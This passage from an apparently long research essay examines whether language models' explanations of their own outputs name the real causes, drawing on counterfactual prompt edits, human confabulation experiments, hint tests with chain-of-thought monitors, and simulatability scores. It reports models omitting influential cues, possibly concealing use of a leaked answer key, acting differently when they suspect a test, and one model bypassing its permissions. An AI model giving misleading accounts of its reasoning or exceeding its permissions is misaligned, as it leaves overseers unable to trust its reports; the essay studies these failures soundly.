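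The labels still depend partly on a model's judgement of whether each response shows the behaviour, so a badly written yes-or-no question could produce misleading rates. The thresholds also exclude some real causes. If a behaviour occurs in 40% of responses and an edit eliminates it, the rate falls by only 40 points, so the claim gets no label. This makes the data less informative about rare behaviours, including dangerous ones.

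CHIVE's records can serve as a test for tools that interpret a model's activations and as training data for models' self-reports. Both uses work because someone has already run the edit and knows the answer.

### A true general answer and a false causal one

Suppose a model chooses between flats by giving a weight of 60 to price, 30 to distance from work and 10 to natural light. It compares flat A with flat B on each feature, with positive numbers meaning that A is better. The flats cost the same, A is slightly closer to work (+0.2), and B gets more light (−0.3). The score for A over B is

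60 × 0 + 30 × 0.2 + 10 × (−0.3) = 0 + 6 − 3 = +3

so the model chooses A. If A were no closer to work than B, the score would be −3 and the model would choose B. If the flats had equally good light, the score would be +6 and it would still choose A. Distance decided the choice.

The model can truthfully say "I weigh price most", but "I chose A for its price" would be false, because A had no advantage in price. A model that knew how heavily it weighs each feature might still make the false claim, by assuming that the feature it weighs most decided the choice. That would often be a good guess, but it fails when the options barely differ on that feature.

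Price did matter here in one sense. If A had been worse on price by more than 0.05, that would have cancelled its lead of 3 points, and the model would have chosen B. A causal claim therefore has to specify which change it is about. Raising A's price enough would change the choice, but A has no price advantage to remove. "I chose A because it was closer and cost no more" would be an accurate report.

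Conversely, a model can correctly identify what caused a particular output while being wrong about its general tendency. Llama 3.3 70B told Blandfort and Pawar that it would never give in to pushback. Suppose it answers a law question correctly, then switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. Asked why, it replies, "Because you said I was wrong." Researchers could check this explanation by replacing the objection with a neutral follow-up. If the model then nearly always keeps its answer, its explanation of the switch was correct, even though its claim that it would never give in was wrong.

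General claims can also be causal. "Users' suggestions change my diagnoses" describes a causal tendency, as "smoking causes cancer" does. Philosophers call this *type causation* and distinguish it from *token causation*, in which one particular event causes another. A causal self-report is a token claim, such as "Your suggestion changed this diagnosis", and evidence for the type claim isn't enough to show that the token claim is true.

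### When there is more than one cause

Changing one thing at a time can give misleading results when causes work together or duplicate each other. Karvonen and colleagues also tested the two parameter names separately, and the first row of the table shows the results. The second row is an invented case in which a user suggests acid reflux and a letter in the prompt from another doctor gives the same diagnosis.

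| Cues | Both present | First only | Second only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "max" and "min": rate of wrong range | 87% | 7% | 17% | 3% |
| Suggestion and letter: rate of acid reflux | 90% | 90% | 90% | 20% |

With randomNum, Gemma rarely makes the mistake unless both names are present. Replacing "min" lowers the error rate by 80 points, and replacing "max" lowers it by 70. These effects add up to far more than 87 points, so they can't be each name's share of the cause. Each name contributes to the mistake only when the other is present.

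In the medical case, removing either cue alone has no effect, because the other is enough. An investigator who removed only one cue at a time would conclude that neither mattered, but removing both lowers the rate by 70 points. Philosophers call this *symmetrical overdetermination*. Lewis thought such cases were a poor test of a theory of causation, since people have no clear intuitions about them. The best self-report probably describes the pattern: "Either your suggestion or the letter would have been enough."

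A backup cause creates a different problem. Suppose the model's chain of thought reads "The letter says acid reflux, so that is the diagnosis", and the model never uses the symptoms. Without the letter, it would have used them and reached the same diagnosis. Deleting the letter therefore doesn't change the diagnosis, even though the model relied on the letter.

In philosophy, this is the problem of *preemption*. In the usual example, one assassin shoots a dictator while another stands ready to shoot if the first does not. The dictator would have died either way, but the first assassin still caused the death. Lewis's solution was to follow the chain of events from the first assassin to the bullet and from the bullet to the death. Researchers could similarly change "acid reflux" to "gastritis" in the model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the diagnosis changes,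 the model was relying on that step.

The correct self-report then depends on the question. The model should answer no if asked whether the letter changed the diagnosis, but yes if asked whether it got the diagnosis from the letter. CHIVE's labels cover only the first kind of question.

### One response or a rate

A causal self-report is about one response, but the experiments measure rates over many. When an effect is large, the rates are also strong evidence about individual responses. If Gemma's 30 original responses were repeated with the parameters renamed but the same random draws in sampling, and only 1 were wrong, at least 25 of the 26 original errors must have depended on the names. Any one of those errors was therefore very probably due to the names, assuming the measured rates are accurate.

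Smaller effects leave more doubt. Adding a request to find bugs reduced the number of errors from 26 to 13, so at least 13 of the original errors would have disappeared. At most 17 could have, because the edited prompt produced 17 correct responses. Even with exact rates, nobody could tell which of the 26 errors would have disappeared.

To compare individual responses, researchers have to keep the luck of the draw the same. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* offers a way to do this. For each possible next token *i*, one can add a random number *g*ᵢ to the logarithm of the token's probability *p*ᵢ and choose the token with the highest total:

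next token = the *i* with the largest log *p*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ

Adding random numbers from the Gumbel distribution to the model's scores (logits) for each possible next token, then choosing the token with the highest total, is equivalent to ordinary sampling. This makes it possible to take a response, infer random numbers that could have produced it, and reuse them after changing the model to see what it would have written instead. The same approach could work for a change to the prompt.

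However, the result depends on an assumption about how sampling uses random numbers. Other methods leave each token's probability unchanged but can lead to different answers about what would have happened in a particular case. It is therefore safer to interpret a causal self-report as a claim about probabilities. "The names misled me" then means that this error would have been much less likely with neutral names.

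### Edits that change too much

An edit can also change more than intended. Deleting the user's suggested diagnosis also makes the prompt shorter and perhaps less personal. Rewriting part of a long transcript can introduce unintended differences elsewhere. To reduce this problem, Karvonen and colleagues have a model describe the difference between the two prompts without knowing the result, and flag edits that alter several things at once. They exclude the flagged edits, about 10% of the total, from their main evaluation.

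They also check whether an effect survives rewording. They describe each edit by its purpose, such as changing an athlete into a musician, and have an agent redo it. About 90% of the effects reappear. The check helps exclude behaviours that shift for no apparent reason, as when a small change in phrasing turns a story's main character from Sarah into Anna.

The result of even a clean edit may fit several explanations. In one investigation, a user asked Qwen3-8B for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". The model portrayed him as the peace-seeking president of real history in 29 of 30 responses, but in only 3 when the agent replaced his name with a fictional one. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge of the real Wilson overrode the user's request. That seems right, but replacing the name removes many facts about Wilson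 at once, so the edit can't show which of them mattered.

### Background conditions

Taken literally, the definition makes nearly everything in the prompt a cause. If someone deleted the randomNum function from the script, Gemma could not misstate its range, and the error rate would fall by 87 points, a larger effect than renaming the parameters has. But "I made this mistake because you showed me the function" would be a useless answer.

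The function is a background condition, like the oxygen in a room where someone strikes a match. One way to separate conditions from causes is to ask what the behaviour is being compared with. Here we want to know why Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. Both answers require the function, so its presence can't explain the difference, but the names can.

This distinction depends on what the person asking already takes for granted, not only on measured effects. That is one reason a list of correct predictions about edits can still be a poor explanation.

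### Causes that no prompt edit can isolate

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits behaviours whose causes have clean counterfactual edits. They give the harder example of a model that behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested, but doesn't write about that suspicion.

An investigator could remove whatever makes the situation look artificial, such as an implausible company name or a password left in plain sight. But that might change the task as well as the model's suspicion. Adding "This is not a test" could make the model more suspicious. Here *X* is an internal state, which editing the prompt affects only indirectly.

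The definition can still apply if researchers change the model's activations instead of its prompt. They would have to find the pattern that represents the suspicion and suppress it without changing anything else. That is difficult, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* found that common intervention techniques have considerable unwanted side effects.

This matters for claims developers already make about their models. Karvonen and colleagues quote a claim from a published safety assessment that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". They point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it not viewed doing so as legitimate. A claim about what a model believed therefore often implies a claim about what it would have done with a different belief, which may be much harder to test.

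### Four kinds of answer to "why"

People who ask why a model did something may want different kinds of information. One kind of answer names a feature of the input, for example by tracing Gemma's mistake to the parameter names. Researchers test such answers by editing the prompt. CHIVE is designed to test only this kind, and Karvonen and colleagues explicitly exclude explanations of a model's internal computation or training data.

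Another kind of explanation names a step in the model's written reasoning. Gemma typically worked through the function correctly, multiplying, rounding down and adding, and then gave a range that contradicted its steps. "I made an arithmetic error" would therefore be a false explanation. To test whether a written step affects the answer, researchers can change it and let the model continue from there.

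An explanation can also describe the internal mechanism, meaning the activations that carried the names' influence to the answer. *Position* (Pres, Li et al., 2026) illustrates how researchers test such explanations with *activation patching*. They run a model on "Paris is the capital of", replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and check whether the answer changes from France to Italy. If it does, the replaced activations carried information about the city.

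The remaining kind of answer concerns training history. Gemma may have seen a lot of code in which a function with these parameter names returned numbers between them. Nobody has tested this, and a direct test would require retraining the model without that code. Karvonen and colleagues recount another case, from earlier research, in which a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated the prompts in its fine-tuning data into English but left the responses in the original language.

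All four kinds of answer can be true of the same output. The Russian reply may depend on something in the prompt, on a pattern in the activations and on the faulty data. The user can reword the prompt, and the developer can repair the data. An answer such as "I was biased towards Russian" is hard to check because it doesn't specify which of these causes it refers to.

### A map of self-descriptions

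Pres and colleagues organise self-descriptions by what the model describes and by the type of explanation it gives. A *counterfactual explanation* concerns two slightly different inputs that lead to different behaviour, while a *property description* concerns what many inputs and outputs have in common. The table paraphrases their examples.

| What the model describes | Counterfactual explanation | Property description |
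| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal mechanisms | "Patching these activations changes my answer because..." | "This feature is active for inputs of a certain kind" |
| Behaviours | "I would refuse this request but not that one" | "I am helpful, harmless and honest" |
| Uncertainty | "I am more confident about this question than that one" | "I get about 70% of maths questions right" |
| Weights | "Training on this example instead of that one would change my behaviour by..." | "Training on this dataset makes me more formal" |

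The property descriptions in the rows for behaviours and uncertainty are general self-descriptions. "Would you have said acid reflux without my suggestion?" belongs with the counterfactual explanations of behaviour. These explanations don't correspond exactly to causal self-reports, because a model could correctly say that it would refuse one request and not another without knowing which difference between them mattered. If the requests differ in only one respect, the prediction also identifies the cause.

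For Pres and colleagues, an accurate self-description is a form of consistency between what a model says about its behaviour and what it does. They express this as a score, which for an explanation of a change in behaviour is

score = 0 if the explanation accounts for the change, and −1 if it does not

Researchers can often calculate such a score just by running the model again. Uncertainty is an exception. To check a model's claim that it gets 70% of maths questions right, they also need the correct answers.

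Developers can also achieve consistency in two ways. If a model claims that it never gives in to pressure but often does, they can train it either to admit this or to stop giving in. Pres and colleagues discuss both approaches. Training the model to stop would make its original claim true, but would not show that it knew anything about itself when it made the claim.

### Reasons and causes

When people ask a model why it gave an answer, it often replies with an argument for the answer, which can be useful but may not be what they asked for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes *normative reasons*, which count in favour of an action, from *motivating reasons*, for which someone actually acts. In its example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but a corrupt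 minister might introduce it to help her husband's company, which sells low-sugar drinks.

Suppose a patient with acid reflux suggests that diagnosis to a model, and the model agrees, citing the burning pain after meals and the relief from antacids. This may be a good medical argument for the diagnosis. But if the model would usually have said gastritis without the suggestion, then the suggestion drove the answer, and the argument is a false account of its cause. A doctor can check this diagnosis by evaluating the argument, but needs to know the cause to decide whether to trust the model with the next patient, who may suggest the wrong disease.

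In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. He argued that "because" must be causal to capture the difference between having a reason and acting for it. When a person has many reasons for an action, he thought only a causal account could single out the one on which they acted (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Donald Herbert Davidson*).

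Philosophers disagree about whether reasons explain actions by causing them. An older article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this causal view dominant, but describes a rival view on which a reason explains an action by making it intelligible from the agent's point of view. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, argues that Davidson's answer has caused confusion and offers a different account, meant to preserve the role of the agent's own reasons. It is also debatable whether a language model has reasons of its own. Researchers can assess a causal self-report without settling either question, by asking whether changing what the model cited would have changed the output.

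Some causes are not reasons in either sense. Karvonen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, with chain of thought switched on, a list of 14 television shows and asked it to pick two for a short story. *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, and the model chose it in all 30 responses, citing its popularity in the written reasoning. When they moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses.

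A show's place on a list is no reason to write a story about it, and the model didn't give it as a reason. Popularity alone can't explain why the model chose the show every time it was listed first, because the show was just as popular at the end of the list. Popularity may still have played a part, since the experiment didn't test whether the model would have chosen an obscure show in first place as often.

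## Plausible explanations that do not give the cause

People also choose things because of their position in a row and then give other reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

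Language models learned to explain themselves largely from text that people wrote, so it helps to know how well people explain their own behaviour. Researchers now test models with the same basic design as the experiments on people. They vary one influence, check that it changes the behaviour, and see whether the explanation mentions it.

### How people explain their own choices

In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. On average, the word pairs doubled the share of students who gave the intended answer (Tide, for the detergent) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

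When the experimenters asked about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. To check these reports, Nisbett and Wilson estimated how many students the pairs had really influenced by subtracting the number who gave the target word without seeing the pairs from the number who gave it after seeing them. They then divided the number who reported an influence by this estimate. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244% across the eight target words. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than the pairs were estimated to have influenced.

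Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold at once. The hard solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third credited this hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

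Nisbett and Wilson base their main argument on a comparison between people's reports about their own judgements and outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked people to read a woman's job application and varied five factors: whether the file said she was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee at her interview, or had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then said how each factor had affected each judgement. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such factors would affect their own judgements. The table shows how the readers' reports correlated with the observers' guesses and with the real effects.

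| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | -0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers agreed with the observers on every judgement, but they were right only about intelligence, which the observers also got right (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups were applying the same common theories about what influences what, such as that good grades make a person seem clever. Similarly, someone who says they enjoyed a party because of the people there may only be saying why people in general enjoy parties.

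They therefore proposed that a correct report shouldn't count as evidence of awareness unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess. The cross-model test applies the same logic to language models.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Each one covers only five factors and compares averages over many people. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so nobody could know how that reader would have responded to another. If the spilled coffee put off a few readers and they knew it, averaging would have hidden their accurate reports. Other psychologists criticised the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of this experiment found evidence that the readers had some access to their mental processes.

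*Telling Just What We Know*, a philosophical article from December 2025, objects to the usual reading of the stockings experiment. It argues that sceptics confuse a mental process with its causes, and that introspection is only supposed to reveal the process. A shopper might have correctly noticed that the last pair seemed the sheerest, without knowing that its position made it seem so. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but not of the shopper's causal self-report, because someone who asks "Why that pair?" may want to know about the effect of position, which the shopper missed.

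People can do much better on other tasks. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each with nine features, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. On average, a participant's reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments on homes, and at 0.57 for films. (The 0.86 is slightly higher than the best result for people that Plunkett and colleagues cite.) Morris and colleagues also paid observers to estimate a participant's weights from a full record of the choices. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the participants apparently used information beyond common sense and the choices themselves.

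But this experiment, like the one by Plunkett and colleagues, tested knowledge of a general policy. All nine features were sensible reasons for a choice, and the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The shoppers got no such instruction and had to identify an odd influence on a single choice.

### Reasons for a choice that someone else made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to show that an individual's explanation of a choice could not be about the choice they had actually made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them why they had chosen it.

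Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting every kind of detection, including in interviews afterwards, they noticed no more than 26%. Many then explained the choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the substituted face had, as when someone who has picked a blonde woman says they liked her dark hair.

Johansson and colleagues call the effect *choice blindness*. Independent raters found explanations of swapped choices just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones, so a listener could not use these qualities to tell them apart. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

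Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers and Johansson and colleagues' participants are standard examples of confabulation. *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on everyday confabulation, defines it as involving no intention to deceive. A confabulated answer can still be correct. A reader who said that the applicant's grades had made her seem intelligent was probably right, even if he or she was only repeating what everyone believes about grades.

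Some participants in these experiments may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews with participants had ruled this out. But in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, an experiment with 87 adolescents, the detection rate was about 10% at the time and between 55% and 58% when the researchers asked afterwards.

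In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) studied this with a computerised version that also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and reported 56% of the swaps at the time. The researchers then told participants about the swaps and asked them to identify the swapped pictures. Participants identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported, and rarely picked a picture that hadn't been swapped. Their pupils had also widened more after unreported swaps than after ordinary trials.

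Ten people had said nothing about any of the swaps. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures anyway.

Grassi and colleagues conclude that people notice the swaps but hesitate to report them. That seems right for the colour photographs. But their second experiment used black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original study, and participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Their pupils widened here too, although pupils might respond to a surprise the person never becomes aware of. So choice blindness probably does happen, but less often than the original 13% suggests.

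Some people sincerely explained a choice they had not made, while others knowingly made up reasons because they thought the experiment called for them. A language model trained to be obliging might do either, or something that resembles both. Lindsey's experiment used a similar trick by planting the word "bread" as an output the model had not chosen.

### The hint test, step by step

Nisbett and Bellows could not test one reader on both versions of the file, but researchers can rerun a language model as often as they like. In the *hint test*, they plant a cue in the prompt, then check whether it changes the answer and whether the model's explanation mentions this effect.

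In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) test whether a cue influences a model's answer. They take questions with two possible answers and add a cue that favours one of them, such as the user's own opinion, a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, or what looks like a leaked answer key. The model writes its chain of thought and gives an answer. Hase and Potts then remove the cue and run the question again. If the two answers differ, they count the cue as having influenced the model. Using only two options keeps this simple, because any switch must be either towards the cue's answer or away from it.

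The last step is to check the explanation with a second model, the monitor. It reads the original question with the cue, the chain of thought and the answer, then predicts how the first model would answer without the cue. If the chain of thought includes "I'll trust the professor here", the monitor should predict a different answer. But if the chain of thought contains only arguments for B on its merits, with no mention of the professor, the monitor will probably make the mistake of predicting B again.

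Hase and Potts used two sets of six cues. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, one set changed the answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 35% of the time on average, and the other 16%.

Scoring the monitor is less straightforward than it sounds. Hase and Potts say that before any training to improve the explanations, the monitor might typically be right about 80% of the time. But if a set of cues changes 16% of answers, a monitor that ignored the reasoning and always predicted "no change" would be right 84% of the time. They therefore use a score called the G-mean:

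G-mean = √(share of cue-driven answers caught × share of other answers correctly cleared)

Suppose the monitor detects 40% of the answers that the cue changed and correctly labels 90% of the rest as unchanged. If cues change 16% of answers, its accuracy is 0.16 × 0.40 + 0.84 × 0.90, or 82%, even though it misses most of the changed answers. Its G-mean is √(0.40 × 0.90) = 0.60. A monitor that always predicted no change would have a G-mean of 0.

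The second term also penalises a model that says every time that the cue influenced its answer. Without this term, such a model would appear perfectly candid. Nisbett and Wilson's students would too, on the words for which too many of them reported an influence.

Turpin and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2023. As Hase and Potts describe their result, models interpreted the evidence in a prompt selectively to reach conclusions that already seemed settled. Later researchers, including Chen and colleagues in 2025, examined whether the chain of thought mentions the role of a cue. Hase and Potts found that, before training on hint tests, larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones, so the problem does not seem to go away with size. That training improved the explanations more than describing the test to the model or having it reason for longer.

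### Reasoning before the answer and explanation after it

Hase and Potts tested chains of thought, which the model writes before it answers. These differ from explanations that a user asks for afterwards, although people often use both to find out why a model said something.

A chain of thought can help cause the answer because the model reads it while producing the answer, whereas a later explanation can only describe a cause, correctly or incorrectly. But even a chain of thought that affects the answer can leave out another cause. Suppose a user suggests acid reflux, and the model then writes that the patient's ambiguous chest pain "sounds like reflux" and bases its diagnosis on that sentence. The sentence affected the diagnosis, but it doesn't reveal that the user's suggestion made the model read the symptom that way. Similarly, the shopper who noticed that the last pair seemed sheerer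 could be giving a real reason for the choice without knowing what made the pair seem sheerer.

A model writes a chain of thought to work on a problem, not to explain itself. If it doesn't mention a cue there, it may not have been trying to describe its influences. The same omission is harder to excuse when the model is answering the question "Why did you say that?"

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested explanations that models gave on request. In their example, Llama 2 answers no when asked whether a biology graduate is a good fit for a senior software job. The experimenter asks it to change the CV, in five words or less, so that it would answer yes, and it changes the degree to computer science. The explanation passes if the model answers yes when given the new CV in a fresh session. The fresh session is essential because,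 in the same conversation, the request for a CV that would get a yes could itself lead the model to answer yes.

The researchers also asked models to list the words they needed for an answer, and checked whether the models could still answer with those words blanked out. The results varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. For the largest Llama 2 model, edits passed the check only on film reviews, while lists of words passed only on two of the other tasks. These models are now old, and newer ones may not show the same pattern.

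Passing such a test doesn't require self-knowledge. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model could pass by imitating people well enough both when it judges the CV and when it edits it. Most people would expect a computer science degree to help. This is an example of Nisbett and Wilson's shared theory, which produces correct explanations when the real cause is the one everybody would guess.

### Omissions, false causes and justifications

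An explanation that omits the cause may still contain nothing false. The students who said that their mother used Tide were presumably telling the truth, and a model can give sound arguments for B without mentioning the professor. To find the omission, a researcher has to suspect the missing cause in advance and vary it, because reading the explanation more carefully would not reveal it. This is why the hint test begins by planting a cause.

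Naming a false cause is easier to detect, because the named cause can be tested. Nisbett and Wilson asked students to read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. Of those who read the description, 86% said it had increased the emotional impact of the passage, but it had made no measurable difference. A model would make this mistake if it said the professor's opinion had persuaded it on a question that it answers the same way without that opinion.

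An explanation can both omit a real cause and name a false one, as it did for the people who credited Maier's twirling weight. These errors need different remedies, because a model will name few false cues if it never mentions cues, and will omit few real ones if it says that every cue influenced it.

A model can also justify its answer without saying how it reached it. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this when it explained that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. That school method does show that the sum is 95, but the model had not used it. Editing the prompt would not have revealed this, since both methods start from the same numbers and give the same result. Lindsey and colleagues could tell only because they had traced the computation inside the model.

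"How did you get 95?" is ambiguous. A teacher who asks a pupil this usually wants to see a valid method, and the model may have learned to treat the question that way. The same description could have been true if the model had written out the carrying before it answered and had used what it wrote.

As with the diagnosis, the difference matters most for predicting the next case. A user who trusts the model's description may misjudge which sums it will get right, since a method that estimates the size and the last digit separately may fail on different sums than the method taught in school.

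### Does leaving out the cue make an explanation unfaithful?

Researchers who use hint tests usually rely on a short argument:

1. The cue changed the model's answer.
2. The model's explanation does not mention the cue.
3. So the explanation is unfaithful.

The first premise needs some care because almost any change to the prompt might make a nearly undecided model switch answers. Hase and Potts mostly have the model pick its most likely token at every step, which removes the randomness of sampling but not this sensitivity. Suppose a cue makes a model switch to the suggested answer on 35 questions out of 100, and an irrelevant sentence of the same length does so on 5. Then only about 30 of the 35 switches are due to the cue's content. If the explanations mention the cue in 15 of the 35 cases, the omission rate seems to be 20 out of 35, or 57%. But if all five accidental switches are among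 the 20 cases where the explanation doesn't mention the cue, the real rate is 15 out of 30, or 50%.

The second premise depends on what counts as a mention. "The professor says B, but let me work it out for myself" names the cue but suggests it had no influence. A search for the word "professor" would count this as an admission. It is better to have a monitor predict what the model would have answered without the cue, because a sentence like this should lead it to predict the same answer.

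Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that a faithful explanation mentions whatever changed the answer. There are several reasons to doubt that assumption.

One reply is that a model that argues for B without mentioning the professor has not denied that the professor influenced it. This is a good reply when the text is a chain of thought. It is weaker when the model has been asked why it chose B, because people normally assume that an answer to that question includes the main reason. Experimenters can also remove the doubt by asking directly about the influence, as Nisbett and Wilson did. The shoppers, who had not mentioned position, then denied that it had affected them. Some of the students denied being influenced and others admitted it, but the admissions were not reliable either, because asking about an influence suggests that there was one. Anyone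 who asks a model such questions therefore has to include cases in which the cue made no difference.

Another objection is that every explanation has to leave out some causes, since nearly everything in a prompt counts as one. Nisbett and Wilson concede something like this about their own experiments. For some students, the word pair "ocean-moon" may have been necessary but not sufficient to make them think of the detergent Tide, so those students may have been right that something else mattered more. The pair could hardly have reminded them of Tide if they had never heard of it.

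The facts in the question, such as the randomNum function in Gemma's prompt, were there with and without the cue. An explanation based only on those facts therefore doesn't show why the model said B and not A.

Users often want to know that a cue influenced the model's answer, even when the cue is good evidence. Hase and Potts deliberately take no position on whether a model should defer to a professor, and train it only to be open about doing so. Suppose a user mentions the professor's view and asks the model for a second opinion. If the model agrees because of the professor, the user hasn't received an independent opinion.

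I think the most serious objection is that a planted sentence recommending an answer is unlike most of what influences a model, so the results may not carry over. They could be too optimistic, because Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report causes correctly when the causes are noticeable and plausible, and a sentence that says "the answer is B" is highly noticeable and plausible. A model that doesn't mention that sentence may do even worse at reporting subtle influences.

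The results could also understate how often models disclose what influenced them. Using a leaked answer key looks like cheating, and training may have discouraged models from admitting to it. A model might then leave out the key but readily mention an innocent influence. Nisbett and Wilson raise the same possibility about the shoppers, who may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

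Some evidence shows that models can also leave out ordinary causes that have nothing to do with cheating. When Karvonen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a list of television shows with no planted hint, the model kept choosing the first show and citing its popularity. This closely parallels the stocking example, but it doesn't show how often models leave out such causes.

A hint test measures how often explanations omit the cause, but only for the cues it uses, and the results may not hold for other cues. After Hase and Potts trained models to be open about cues in favor of an answer, the models became more open about those cues but not about cues against an answer.

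## Judging an explanation by the behaviour it lets others predict

A hint test works only if the planted cue changes some of the model's answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that newer models increasingly resist such cues, so the test has less to measure, whether or not explanations have improved. They instead measure an explanation's *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well it helps an observer predict what the model will do when the input changes. An explanation that describes what drives the model's behaviour should help an observer make these predictions.

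The monitor in Hase and Potts's experiments made one such prediction, about how the model would answer without the cue. Broader tests involve predictions about many changes and don't require anyone to suspect a particular cause beforehand.

### Eagles, penguins and pork belly

The general idea goes back at least to 2017. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) say in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that they were the first to apply it to free-form text explanations. In their simplest example, a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to say that penguins can fly. If it says they can't, that answer is correct, but the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers.

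The observer has to predict answers to altered questions because an explanation often gives away the answer to the original one.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning and explain their answers. For each explanation, language models wrote ten related questions. People then read the explanation and worked out which answer, if any, it implied for each new question. The explanation's *precision* is the share of these implied answers that match the model's actual answers. Its *generality* is one minus the average similarity between the questions for which it implies an answer, so an explanation that applies to more varied questions scores higher.

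GPT-4, for instance, said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because the sandwich contains bacon and people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't. The explanation was factually correct and well argued, but it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer the pork belly question.

Precision averaged about 80%, with no clear difference between reasoning written before the answer and explanations written afterwards. To check the measure, the researchers made models argue for the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

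Precision barely correlated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01). The plausibility ratings were noisy, but different people's ratings still correlated at 0.39, so noise alone doesn't explain the result. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to give explanations people approve of may not make those explanations more useful for predicting behaviour.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. The models answered 76% of the original questions correctly, so an observer who knew the right answers and assumed the models would give them might have done nearly as well without reading any explanations.

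### Counting only what the explanation adds

Mayne and colleagues therefore have each observer make two predictions, one without the explanation and one with it. Their score, *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG), is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose observers predict a model's answers with an accuracy of 0.70 without the explanations and 0.79 with them. The gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so

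NSG = (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30

An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and 0 means they made no difference overall. A negative score means observers would have done better without them. The score is a net figure, so the explanations in this example might have corrected 15 of the 30 errors in 100 predictions and introduced 6 new ones.

The experiment covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, or which group a self-driving car should spare. For each question, the model chose between two answers and explained its choice.

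For six of the datasets, the altered question was another real case that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level. The researchers built the self-driving car dilemmas separately. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions, or 7,000 in all. Five language models, four of them also among the 18, acted as the observers, or *predictors*. They always saw the original question and answer, so the score doesn't credit an explanation for what the answer alone reveals.

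The table shows the models with the lowest and highest scores, and three of the most capable ones.

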